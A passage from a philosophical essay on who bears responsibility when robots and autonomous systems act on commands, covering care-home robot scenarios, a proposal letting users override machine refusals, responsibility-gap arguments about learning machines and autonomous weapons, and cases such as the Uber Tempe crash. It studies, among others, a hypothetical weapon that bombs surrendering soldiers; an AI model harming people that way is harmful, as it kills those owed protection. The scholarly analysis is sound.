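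The result changes again if she says only "clear the table by the window" and the robot guesses that she means the table with the tablets. She authorised the robot to clear a table but did not choose between the two tables, although a literal reading of the principle still makes her responsible. The robot chose after she had finished speaking, and it cannot bear the blame, so the relevant person is whoever decided how it would choose.

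That person decided how confident the robot had to be to act without asking. It may have been an engineer at the manufacturer, or a manager at the home who gave too little weight to a missed dose because she was tired of the robot's questions. Though neither could have foreseen this particular confusion over two tables, both could foresee that people would give vague orders, because people do so all the time, and they chose how the robot would respond. By Feinberg's test, the nurse's vagueness is so expectable that it hardly weakens the connection between that choice and the harm.

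The nurse still bears some responsibility, especially if the home had warned her that the robot guesses. An engineer who lets a robot pick any one of several identical chairs has done nothing wrong. Responsibility shifts most to the designer when the robot could easily have asked for clarification and a wrong guess could do serious harm.

If the robot asks which table to clear, the nurse may already have left the room. If a colleague tells it to clear the table with the tablets, he becomes the last commander for that choice. If he is also a nurse and the robot described both tables, it is fair to hold him responsible, because he made the choice himself. If the robot asked only "left or right?", whoever designed the question shares responsibility, as the companies behind the Cali list did. The original nurse is less responsible, although she left after giving an incomplete instruction.

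The wording of the question also matters. If the robot asks "Which table should I clear?", the colleague is being asked to decide. If it asks "Which table did she mean?", he is only giving evidence about somebody else's intention, and he can be honestly wrong about that without having ordered anything. The robot should not accept a choice about medicine from a care assistant who has no authority over it. A robot designed to take an answer from anyone in the room would replace an underspecified command with an unauthorised one.

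In the last case, nobody answers the robot's question. The robot waits beside the tables, and a confused resident swallows tablets meant for someone else. The principle doesn't help here, because nobody commanded the robot to wait. Responsibility depends on who should have answered. The nurse is responsible if the question reached her and she ignored it, and the home is responsible if it sent questions to a screen that nobody watched. The designers may share responsibility if they gave the robot no way to raise the alarm.

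The last-commander principle is therefore fair only when the rule on defective commands, or something like it, has ensured that the last command includes the important choice. But adopting both rules gives people a reason to leave a robot's question for somebody else, because whoever answers it becomes the last commander. A home that used both would have to hold staff responsible for the questions they ignore as well as the commands they give.

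### Overriding a refusal

When a commander overrides a robot's refusal, the robot has already told her what is wrong and she has decided to go ahead anyway, so her command is more likely to be informed than an ordinary order. The position paper *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this exchange formal. The robot must justify its refusal, with a safety analysis if the objection concerns safety, or with the norm and the reasons behind it if the objection is moral or legal. The user must then show that she has the authority to override the refusal, and must consent to assume liability. If the objection is moral or legal, she must also contest the robot's reasons in a dialogue.

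They would let users override some refusals and not others:

| Reason for refusal | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical | Yes |
| Antisocial | Yes |
| Illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

On this view, machines are tools that extend a person's will, so a person should be able to require one to break a norm if she understands that it will do so and accepts liability. For example, a passenger who needs to reach a hospital could force a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. Danger to bystanders is different because nearby workers cannot consent to a risk the way an operator can.

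That distinction is sound but hard to apply by category. An illegal U-turn on an empty street may endanger nobody. In traffic, the same turn is also unsafe for other people, and the table has opposite entries for illegality and danger to others. Slavkovik and colleagues' example of a user accepting a risk to herself is a surgeon who insists on a risky approach that a medical robot refuses, but the patient bears that risk. In another example, a robot guide dog refuses to lead its blind owner across a road because a driver is running a red light. Slavkovik and colleagues say the owner should have no power to override it, although under the table, overrides are allowed when the danger is to the user.

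The "unethical" category is harder to defend. One robot in the paper refuses to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. According to the table, the user may override this refusal. But the recipients cannot consent to fraud, just as factory workers cannot consent to being struck by a robot arm. If lack of consent rules out an override in the factory, it should also rule one out here.

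### What accepting liability cannot settle

When a user accepts liability, she agrees to bear a cost. If she is the only person at risk, this may be all that fairness requires, provided she understands the risk. When the risk falls on someone else, her agreement gives the injured person somebody to claim against, which is valuable if the user has money or insurance. It does not waive the injured person's claims against the manufacturer or the robot's owner, because the user has no right to give those claims up.

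Accepting responsibility for an order does not make the act permissible either. A nurse who wants to throw away a resident's tablets cannot gain the right to do so by promising to pay for the consequences. The resident has a claim to her medicine, and the nurse would owe her compensation for violating that claim. A record of an override is good evidence that the commander knew what she was doing and may justify blaming her more. But recording an override should not be enough to make the robot carry out an order that harms other people.

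Champagne and Tonkens go further and propose that someone accept responsibility before anyone knows what the robot will do. They are answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. Sparrow objects that blaming the officer who ordered the weapon's use would sometimes make her entirely responsible for actions she had no control over (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

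Champagne and Tonkens agree that it would be unfair to impose this responsibility on the commander, but they think it becomes fair if she accepts it freely. A president or general would give a "blank check", accepting blame, praise and punishment for whatever the robots do as a condition of holding office. They compare this with a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' actions even when no clear causal chain links her to them. They argue that nobody should deploy the robots unless someone accepts these terms. They do not endorse such weapons, and their proposal concerns only machines that can choose their own ends, which no existing military robot could do when they wrote.

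The person who accepts responsibility under this proposal is usually not the last commander, and may have accepted it years before a soldier gives the order that starts the mission. The proposal therefore supports having a known holder of responsibility, but it bases that responsibility on consent and rank rather than on who gave the last order. A nurse who starts work at a home that has a robot has not agreed to anything comparable.

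*Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (Kiener, 2022) objects that nobody can become blameworthy by agreeing to be blamed, because blame is fitting only if a person is at fault. If the commander took every reasonable precaution and had good reason to use the weapon, she is not at fault when it unexpectedly kills civilians, even if she agreed beforehand to take the blame. If she was reckless, she deserves blame whether or not she agreed to it.

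Champagne and Tonkens could reply that accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an unpredictable weapon does is itself a risk, and that whoever takes this risk should bear moral responsibility for the outcome. Sometimes it is a risk, but then the signer is to blame for taking it without justification, and her signature only helps to prove that she took it.

Punishment without fault does not justify the proposal either. The law sometimes punishes people without proof that they were blameworthy, but Kiener notes that it usually does so for lesser offences that carry little stigma, not for war crimes. Letting the commander refuse responsibility for particular missions would make the proposal somewhat less unfair, but the more freely she could refuse, the more often nobody would have accepted responsibility.

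In Kiener's view, a person can choose to take on a duty to answer for the harm, which may extend to apologising, checking on the people affected and preventing a repetition. He compares this to making a promise, which also creates a new duty. A person can take on the duty before or after the harm, but only if she was involved in developing or using the system, because a stranger's explanation would mean little to the victims.

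Responsibility accepted in advance seems most defensible when it is a promise to investigate any harm and report the findings. The manager of a care home could make this promise to every family about the home's robot. She can keep it even when a nurse gave the last command and neither of them was at fault.

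## Relayed orders, long missions and unforeseen acts

In the care home, the person who gives the robot its last command is usually in the same room, and the robot acts within seconds. In an army, an order may pass through several people before anyone acts on it. A machine may also act hours after its last order, or do something that nobody in the chain expected. The further the act is from the last order, the less obvious it is why the person who gave that order should answer for the act.

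### The charge of the Light Brigade

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, Russian troops captured several British guns from Ottoman soldiers on a ridge near Balaclava. Lord Raglan, the British commander-in-chief, was watching from high ground and believed the Russians were about to take the guns away. He decided to send the cavalry, and his quartermaster-general, Richard Airey, wrote an order for them "to advance rapidly to the front" and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". Airey did not specify which guns, or where the front was.

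Captain Louis Nolan carried the order down to Lord Lucan, the cavalry commander. Lucan could not see the captured guns from the valley floor, but he could see a Russian battery at the far end. There were more Russian guns on the slopes on either side. By Lucan's account, he asked which guns Raglan meant, and Nolan waved an arm and said, "There, my lord, is your enemy; there are your guns."

Lucan thought Nolan meant the battery at the end of the valley and ordered Lord Cardigan, who led the Light Brigade, to attack it. Cardigan objected that there were guns in front and on both flanks. Lucan answered that they had no choice but to obey. About 670 men charged, and more than 100 of them died. Nolan was one of the first killed, so nobody could ask him afterwards which guns he had meant.

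Raglan's command was underspecified, though he may not have noticed, because he could see the captured guns. Lucan asked for clarification, as a robot should, but from a messenger who had no authority to change the command. Airey had marked the order "Immediate", and sending a rider back up to Raglan would have taken valuable time.

Read literally, the last-commander principle makes Cardigan responsible because he ordered the brigade to advance, even though he understood the danger and had protested. A defender of the principle could reply that Cardigan only passed on a decision, and that Lucan was the last person to authorise this attack, because he decided that "the guns" were the ones at the end of the valley. Responsibility would then fall on Lucan, who misread a vague order, rather than on Raglan and Airey, who were responsible for its wording, or Nolan, who had the best chance to explain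 it.

Raglan also blamed Lucan, writing in his report that Lucan had acted on a "misconception" of the order and had thought himself bound to attack whatever the risk. The government recalled Lucan and refused his request for a court martial. Raglan had a point, since a general should use more judgement than a messenger. But his order made sense only to someone who shared his view of the battlefield. A mistake like Lucan's was easy to predict, so it does little to excuse Raglan.

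A robot that receives a relayed order should therefore be able to trace it to its author and ask him any questions. It also helps if the author states the order's purpose. If Airey had added that Raglan wanted to save the captured guns on the ridge, Lucan would have had no reason to rely on Nolan's gesture.

### Responsibility at several levels

Raglan and Lucan made mistakes, but neither committed a war crime. When soldiers commit one, the law can hold people at several levels of the chain of command responsible for it.

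A soldier on trial may plead that he was obeying a superior. The judges at Nuremberg, who tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, could treat such orders as a reason for a lighter sentence but not for acquittal. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, allows the defence only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to commit genocide is always manifestly unlawful. Whoever gave the unlawful order is also guilty, so usually both people are to blame.

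Under the doctrine of command responsibility, an officer can be guilty without having ordered anything. The Rome Statute applies this doctrine to a military commander whose forces commit crimes because she failed to control them properly. She is criminally responsible if she knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that her forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and did not do everything reasonable in her power to prevent the crimes or have them investigated.

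Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* gives an example of moral blame at several levels. During a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, the American soldier Steven Green and his accomplices raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green also killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had enlisted him under a waiver despite his criminal record. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill people. On a screening form, he had listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". Schieman holds Green fully to blame but also blames his superiors for leaving him on duty.

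Nobody ordered these murders, so the last-commander principle cannot explain what Green's superiors did wrong. They left an unfit man in a post where he could kill. An officer who keeps a drone in service after it has repeatedly fired at the wrong targets makes the same mistake, and she is at fault even if somebody else orders its next mission.

Miller (2025) describes a lawful killing that involves more people. A soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb beside a road. A drone films the man, analysts study the footage and agree with the soldier, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Miller holds all of them jointly morally responsible for the death, because each deliberately did his part towards a shared end. The order does not excuse the operator, because he chose to fire and should have refused if the attack had been unlawful.

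However, Miller allows that an army's rules might make the commander alone institutionally responsible, meaning responsible because of his post. This may be the most defensible reading of paragraph 510. An organisation can make the last commander answerable for an attack, as long as nobody concludes that the analysts and the operator are blameless.

### Conflicting and forged commands

A robot may also receive orders from two people who do not know about each other's orders. Suppose a nurse tells the care-home robot to stay beside an unsteady resident. A colleague later calls it to the kitchen, and the resident falls. The colleague gave the last order, but only the robot had received both. If it obeyed the newer order without mentioning the older one, whoever designed it to do that is mainly at fault. If it told the colleague that it was supporting a resident and she insisted, she is responsible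 for the fall.

Gillespie's hierarchy avoids some of these conflicts by giving each machine a single superior. A robot that must serve several people should give priority to the person with authority over what is at stake, not to whoever spoke last. The cook's authority over the kitchen does not allow him to withdraw support from a resident.

Forged commands make it harder to prove who gave an order. If a thief steals the manager's password and orders the robot to unlock the medicine trolley, the thief is the last commander and deserves the blame, but the log shows the manager's name. An enquiry that relied on that name would blame the wrong person, so the log should also record how the robot checked who was giving the order. The home may share responsibility if it protected the password badly.

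The thief could also record a nurse saying "unlock the trolley" in the afternoon and play the recording that night. The nurse did give this command and had the authority to, but only for the afternoon. A digital signature would not stop a thief who could copy the whole signed message, unless the message included a time or serial number and the robot accepted it only once.

### Commands from another machine

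Sometimes the most recent instruction comes from a machine. Miller reduces his drone case to two people, an analyst who identifies the target and an operator who fires. Each relies on the other, and both want the target killed only if he is burying a bomb. If machines replace both people, the firing program depends on the identifying program, but not the other way round. The programs share no aim, and neither understands why it matters whether the target is guilty. Miller concludes that the programs don't act jointly and cannot be morally responsible.

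Anyone applying paragraph 510 must then look for the human behind the machine's instruction, and there may be several. Suppose a program that checks prescriptions wrongly flags two of a resident's medicines as dangerous together and sends the robot a command to take one away, so the resident misses her dose. A pharmacist wrote the program's rules last year, the manager connected it to the robot in March, and a nurse switched the robot on this morning.

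The order in which the three people acted doesn't show how responsible each of them was. The nurse gave the most recent human command, but she had the least to do with the mistake. The pharmacist may be to blame for a bad rule. The manager decided that the robot could act on the program's conclusion without anyone checking it, and she came closest to authorising the removal.

In many cases, Miller would keep a human in a position to intervene. In one of his arrangements, one machine selects a target and another attacks it after a delay, during which a person can stop the attack. That person is responsible for failing to stop it only if she has enough time and information to judge. When many aircraft attack at once, nobody can assess each target separately, so Miller requires a judgement only about whether to begin the response.

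### Orders given hours earlier

A decision to start something can cover many later acts, but only if they are similar enough, as when an automated gun fires at one incoming rocket after another.

Suppose that at ten in the evening, a night nurse tells a robot to lock away any tablets it finds in the dining room. At seven the next morning, a day nurse puts out a resident's tablets, and the robot locks them in a trolley. This fits the wording of the order, but the night nurse was thinking of tablets left over from supper, could not have known about the morning dose and has since gone home. She authorised a kind of act without considering this instance, and by seven she no longer had authority over the dining room. If she had said "until six", the order would have covered only what she had in mind.

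Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a more thorough way to give orders in advance, an "advance control directive" in which a commander would set out what a machine may and may not do while nobody can intervene. Devitt is concerned with machines that act too fast for people to follow, machines that do so little for so long that people stop paying attention, and groups of machines too large for one person to supervise. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

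The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations that run at a human pace. The simulations would slow down a computer defence system that reacts in milliseconds and speed up an undersea voyage that takes weeks. The team could also corrupt or delay the simulated sensor data to see what the machine would do. The directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and the risks she accepts. It would also distinguish behaviour that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised.

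This is a good reply to much of the problem with standing orders. A commander who has watched a machine handle hundreds of simulated situations has a much better claim to have authorised what it does in a similar one. She also has to consider what the machine will fail to do, or she leaves the choice of whether to act to the software. Devitt asks, for example, whether an unmanned vessel that passes a stranded boat should help the people on board, even if helping would reveal its position.

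Devitt takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. She acknowledges that these directives have often made no difference to what matters for patients, partly because medical conditions change quickly and in ways few patients can plan for. She replies that a machine is easier to limit than a human and will not change its mind about the agreement. That is true, but it doesn't address changing conditions, which are at least as common in war as in hospitals.

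The comparison also fails because a commander decides what may happen to other people, who have not consented. Doctors are right to respect a patient's refusal of a feeding tube because she consents to what happens to her own body. Devitt points out that the commander does take some risk, since she may face legal responsibility and lasting distress if the machine does harm. This gives her a reason to be careful, but no right to consent for anyone else. The directive can show that she thought hard about a risk to civilians, but it can't show that the risk was acceptable.

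Devitt also recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Mission orders, which state the aim and leave the method to subordinates, might have worked better. Soldiers can abandon a plan that no longer makes sense, whereas a machine under a directive follows whichever branch seems to fit. Devitt leaves open whether such machines will be predictable enough.

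It is also uncertain who the last commander would be. Devitt says the officer who prepares and signs the directive needs an intimate knowledge of the machine, and suggests that her superior should understand it and accept ultimate responsibility. But a third officer may launch the machine a week later, and he would be the last commander although he wrote none of the rules. It seems fairest for the first officer to answer for the rules, and for the officer who launches the machine to answer for judging that present conditions match the ones she planned for.

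### Machines that learn

No directive can cover behaviour that a machine has not yet learned. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence assumed that a system would behave predictably after receiving its orders, but philosophers had already argued that machines which learn would break this assumption. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave an early version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

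1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. She has enough control only if she can predict how it will behave and act on that prediction.
3. Nobody can predict what a machine that goes on learning while it works will do in a particular situation.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold anybody responsible for what such a machine does.

Matthias explains the first two premises with ordinary products. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns down his house, he is responsible, because everybody knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible. An operating manual likewise passes control from the manufacturer to the user by describing how the machine will behave.

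The third premise concerns the way people build learning machines. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct her mistakes. A neural network's knowledge is spread over many numbers that nobody can read directly, so its programmer can only test how it responds. If the network learns by trial and error during use, as a building's elevator controller might, it has to make some mistakes to improve. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. He suggests that perhaps nobody can fairly be blamed.

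The third premise is true of particular events but much less plausible for kinds of events. A company that lets a robot dog experiment with ways of walking in homes with small children can foresee that it will sometimes move faster. In another of Matthias's examples, the designers of a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples accepted more false alarms so that it would miss fewer cancers. They could not predict which healthy patients would receive a frightening diagnosis, but they knew that some would, and they can explain why they thought this was justified.

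Matthias considers statistical knowledge only briefly, saying that it doesn't guarantee against errors and therefore doesn't settle who is responsible. But people are often responsible for risks even when they can't be sure of the outcome. A driver who goes through a village at twice the speed limit is responsible for the risk she creates, even though she doesn't know whether she will hit anyone.

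His claim that society cannot do without such machines is also too general. It may be true of some medical or traffic systems, but families can manage without a toy that gallops. Some machines can also finish learning before they go into service. Miller points out that a weapon that cannot update itself during a mission may be fairly predictable, especially if it has a short range and little explosive power, and no civilians are nearby.

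### Sparrow's argument about war crimes

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. In his example, a weapon deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It has its own reasons for doing so, but they don't justify the attack. His argument has five premises:

1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
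2. The designers are not responsible, because they built the weapon to make choices that they could not predict or control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders did not determine which targets it chose.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish a machine.
5. Nobody else is a suitable candidate.

If all of these are true, using such weapons is wrong even if they kill fewer innocent people than human soldiers do. Matthias wanted society to find a way to deal with the gap, but Sparrow goes further and treats it as a reason not to use the weapons.

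The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise about the commander. In his version of the case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone comes upon surrendering soldiers, mistakes them for legitimate targets and bombs them. The commander never authorised that attack and could not have stopped it.

Under Himmelreich's strict definition, a person controls an outcome if she could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she didn't. A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular building therefore controls whether the drone bombs it. The commander of the patrol doesn't control whether the drone bombs these soldiers, because the drone might easily have met somebody else or nobody.

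She does control whether there is a risk that it will bomb somebody wrongly, because this can happen only if she gives the order. Himmelreich therefore thinks she is responsible for imposing the risk, though not for the bombing as such. He compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but nobody would accept this as an excuse.

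The killer wants somebody to die and the commander does not, so Himmelreich adds a case in which the person giving the order means well. A mountain rescue leader sends her team to save an injured climber, in an attempt everyone knows is dangerous. The climber and one of the rescuers die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but she should still explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise. Whether she is also to blame depends on what she knew and how carefully she decided.

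This reply shows that a commander can be answerable for harm she did not choose, but it is less informative about blame. Himmelreich says the commander controls the outcome that the drone goes out and bombs some target or none, which means little more than that she controls whether it goes out. How much blame she deserves depends on the size of the risk and the reasons for taking it, and a definition of control cannot supply those.

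It also gives little support to the idea that the last commander alone is responsible. Suppose the drone attacks the wrong target in 1 of every 200 engagements in tests, and each mission involves 20 engagements. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack per mission is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. An officer who orders one mission will probably see nothing go wrong. For a general who approves 50 such missions, or 1,000 engagements, the chance is more than 99 per cent. The general can foresee a wrongful attack with near certainty, although somebody else will give the last order before it happens.

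### Answers from the chain of command

Several writers deny that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility in the military chain of command. Schieman takes a similar view and challenges Sparrow's idea that nobody else can be responsible when an agent acts on its own ends. By that standard, he says, no soldier has ever acted autonomously, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. Their commanders share responsibility for how they fight, especially when there is reason to doubt that the soldiers can tell combatants from civilians.

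Schieman treats autonomous weapons as sophisticated tools without moral understanding. Officers who send out a weapon they have reason to distrust are in much the same position as Green's superiors. Schieman worries more that many people will share the blame for wrongful killings than that nobody will, because officers will need more foresight and competence than before.

Miller extends this responsibility beyond the officers. Political leaders and commanders who use a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller also thinks armies can close some gaps by creating posts with clear duties, such as checking a machine's choice of target, and holding the people who fill them to account.

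These arguments are strongest when somebody was careless. If a commander tested the weapon properly, had good reason to use it and kept civilians away, nobody may be to blame for an accident. Matthias accepts the same result for ordinary machines. When an operator loses a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. The loss of a rover wrongs nobody, but the families of dead soldiers or civilians can still expect an explanation.

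The law is harder to adapt than the moral argument. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that existing legal mechanisms are inadequate because autonomous weapons could do things that would be crimes if a person did them intentionally, and nobody could be held responsible. Command responsibility may not help, because it normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine cannot form a criminal intention. Some civilian deaths already go unpunished because human soldiers can kill by honest mistake without committing a crime. Legislators have to judge whether machines would greatly increase the number of such deaths.

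A commander may find it convenient to believe in a responsibility gap. DKI APCSS warns that the most pressing danger is that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement, not that machines will acquire a moral status of their own. An officer who chose an unreliable weapon can blame something inexplicable in the software instead of her choice.

### Blame for the nearest human

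The opposite mistake is to blame whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. She uses "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people misattribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

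Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for a sane, well-meaning person whose role in a complicated system leaves him without the knowledge or control to act well, unlike a soldier who deliberately breaks the rules. He may have a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation by pressing a button. The last-commander principle would make him responsible because he pressed it.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard it can be to tell misplaced blame from fair blame. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

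The NTSB found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. To reduce false alarms, they had also made the software wait a second before reacting to an emergency, and it recognised this one only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had set the car manufacturer's emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving.

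Vasquez had looked down repeatedly during the trip. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The investigators also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests as contributing factors.

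In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez bore some of the blame, because watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But nobody at Uber faced criminal charges for the decisions that made her inattention so dangerous. The company gave one person a monotonous task in which attention predictably fades, and its engineers removed or delayed the systems that might have compensated for that.

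Vasquez's last command before the crash was to put the car into automated mode, and there was nothing wrong with that. She was at fault for failing to keep watching the road over the next 19 minutes. If she had watched it the whole time, and Herzberg had stepped out too late for anyone to brake, Vasquez would still have been the last person to give the car an order.

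## Commanders who misunderstand what the robot can do

Vasquez knew that her car might fail, because Uber paid her to watch for failures. But most people who give orders to robots have never tested one. They rely on a manual, a colleague or what the robot did last time, and they can give a clear order while misunderstanding what it will lead to.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Blaming someone for a harm is usually fair only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what her act would cause. The second requirement is called the knowledge condition. A commander can meet it without understanding the robot's software, just as a driver can know what the brake pedal does without understanding hydraulics. She needs to know roughly what the robot will do in response to her order, and when it is likely to do something else.

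Suppose the care-home robot sorts tablets into residents' trays. A nurse tells it to fill the two o'clock trays, and it puts a heart tablet in the wrong tray because it cannot reliably tell two kinds of white tablet apart. The nurse did not know this, and whether she is to blame depends on why she did not know.

Her ignorance may have been unavoidable. If the makers tested the robot thoroughly, and it confuses the tablets only in an unusual light that nobody had reason to try, perhaps nobody is to blame, though the home still owes the resident an explanation.

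The nurse's misunderstanding may have been careless. If the home ran a training session about white tablets and she skipped it, she should have known, and she is to blame. If the home bought the robot and never arranged any training, the manager is more to blame than she is.

The maker may have caused the commander's misunderstanding. Suppose it knew from its own tests that the robot confuses the two tablets once in every fifty trays, but promised in its brochure that the robot recognises every medicine. A nurse took reasonable care if she read the brochure and had no reason to doubt it. The maker is mainly to blame, because it knew about the danger and led her to believe there was none.

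The nurse gave the same order and was the last commander in all these cases. The last-commander principle therefore gives the same result each time, although she is clearly at fault only if she was careless.

Unavoidable ignorance is probably rarer than it looks, because the maker could often have easily discovered what the user has no way of learning. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well on new pictures, but it was only detecting snow, which most of the wolf pictures had in the background. A user could not have known this from the results, but anyone who tried a picture of a husky in the snow would have found out.

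People who hand over a machine can also fail to pass on what they know about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a fuel gauge that always reads 10 per cent too high. A crew that knows about the error can fly safely, but a new crew can't unless somebody tells them. If the new crew runs out of fuel, the person who should have told them is at fault, even though the pilots gave every command.

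### Misunderstandings behind proper commands

This kind of misunderstanding is hard for a robot to detect, because none of the five conditions for a properly constructed command concerns what the commander believes about the robot. Suppose a nurse wrongly thinks the robot checks that residents have taken their tablets before it clears a table. She tells it to clear table two, which meets all five conditions, and it locks away a dose that the resident still needs.

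She also said exactly what she meant, unlike the nurse who mixed up the table numbers. The robot would not have exposed her mistake by repeating the command back to her, but it could have told her that it would lock up the tablets without checking whether anyone had taken them.

### Air Inter Flight 148

Trained professionals can misunderstand a machine in a similar way. On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a page by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the crew had planned to land on runway 23 but learned this would delay them. They accepted runway 05 when already very close to the start of the approach.

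According to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, the aircraft was at 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon, when it began to descend at 3,300 feet per minute instead of the normal 800. Two miles further on, it hit the mountain at 2,620 feet. It had lost 2,380 feet, descending at an angle of about 11 degrees. On the normal path, it would have descended at 3.3 degrees and lost 700 feet, which would have put it at about 4,300 feet.

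The autopilot had two descent modes. In one, pilots set an angle in degrees, and in the other, a vertical speed in feet per minute. The panel showed the number in the same place in both modes. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "33". In the leading account of the accident, the captain wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode and descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

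The French commission of investigation published its findings in the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). RVS notes that the investigation produced no definitive explanation for the descent rate, so the "33" account remains a hypothesis. Adenot and Nehme's *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis* describes two versions of it. The captain may have forgotten to change the mode, or he may have meant to stay in vertical-speed mode and dialled 3.3 out of habit, having worked out that angle in his briefing. The commission also did not rule out a failure of the control unit. The match between the planned angle and the actual descent rate is good circumstantial evidence of a wrong entry, but it fits both versions equally well.

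If the captain forgot to change the mode, this was mode confusion, in which a machine gives the same input different meanings in different modes and the user is wrong about which mode it is in. If he dialled an angle out of habit in a mode he had chosen deliberately, it was a slip. A clearer sign of the current mode might have prevented the confusion but not the slip. Showing all four digits of the vertical speed could have helped in either case, because "3300" looks nothing like "3.3".

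The captain presumably knew that the autopilot had two modes, but he seems to have missed which mode it was in or what the number on the panel meant. Adenot and Nehme conclude from the cockpit transcripts that the crew were more worried about their heading than about altitude and speed. It was the crew's job to check, but the panel was easy to misread. According to the Aviation Safety Network's summary, the commission thought that the design of the controls could have contributed to the accident.

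The flight computer at Cali showed the pilot a list of options, but the autopilot at Strasbourg had no need to do so because the command it received was complete. A robot designed to consider how much could be lost might still have queried the command, since few pilots near mountains want to descend at four times the normal rate. The crew would have had about 43 seconds to answer.

### Benavides v. Tesla

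Unlike the Strasbourg crew, who were professional pilots, George McGee was an ordinary motorist. He bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo in Florida. The car's Autopilot features steered it within its lane and controlled its speed.

On 25 April 2019, McGee was a few miles from home on a two-lane rural road, most of it unlit. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but he pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake.

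These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sets out what the two sides agreed on and disputed before the trial. McGee accepted that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs and that watching the road was his job. But he also thought his car would stop before hitting a parked car ahead. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much."

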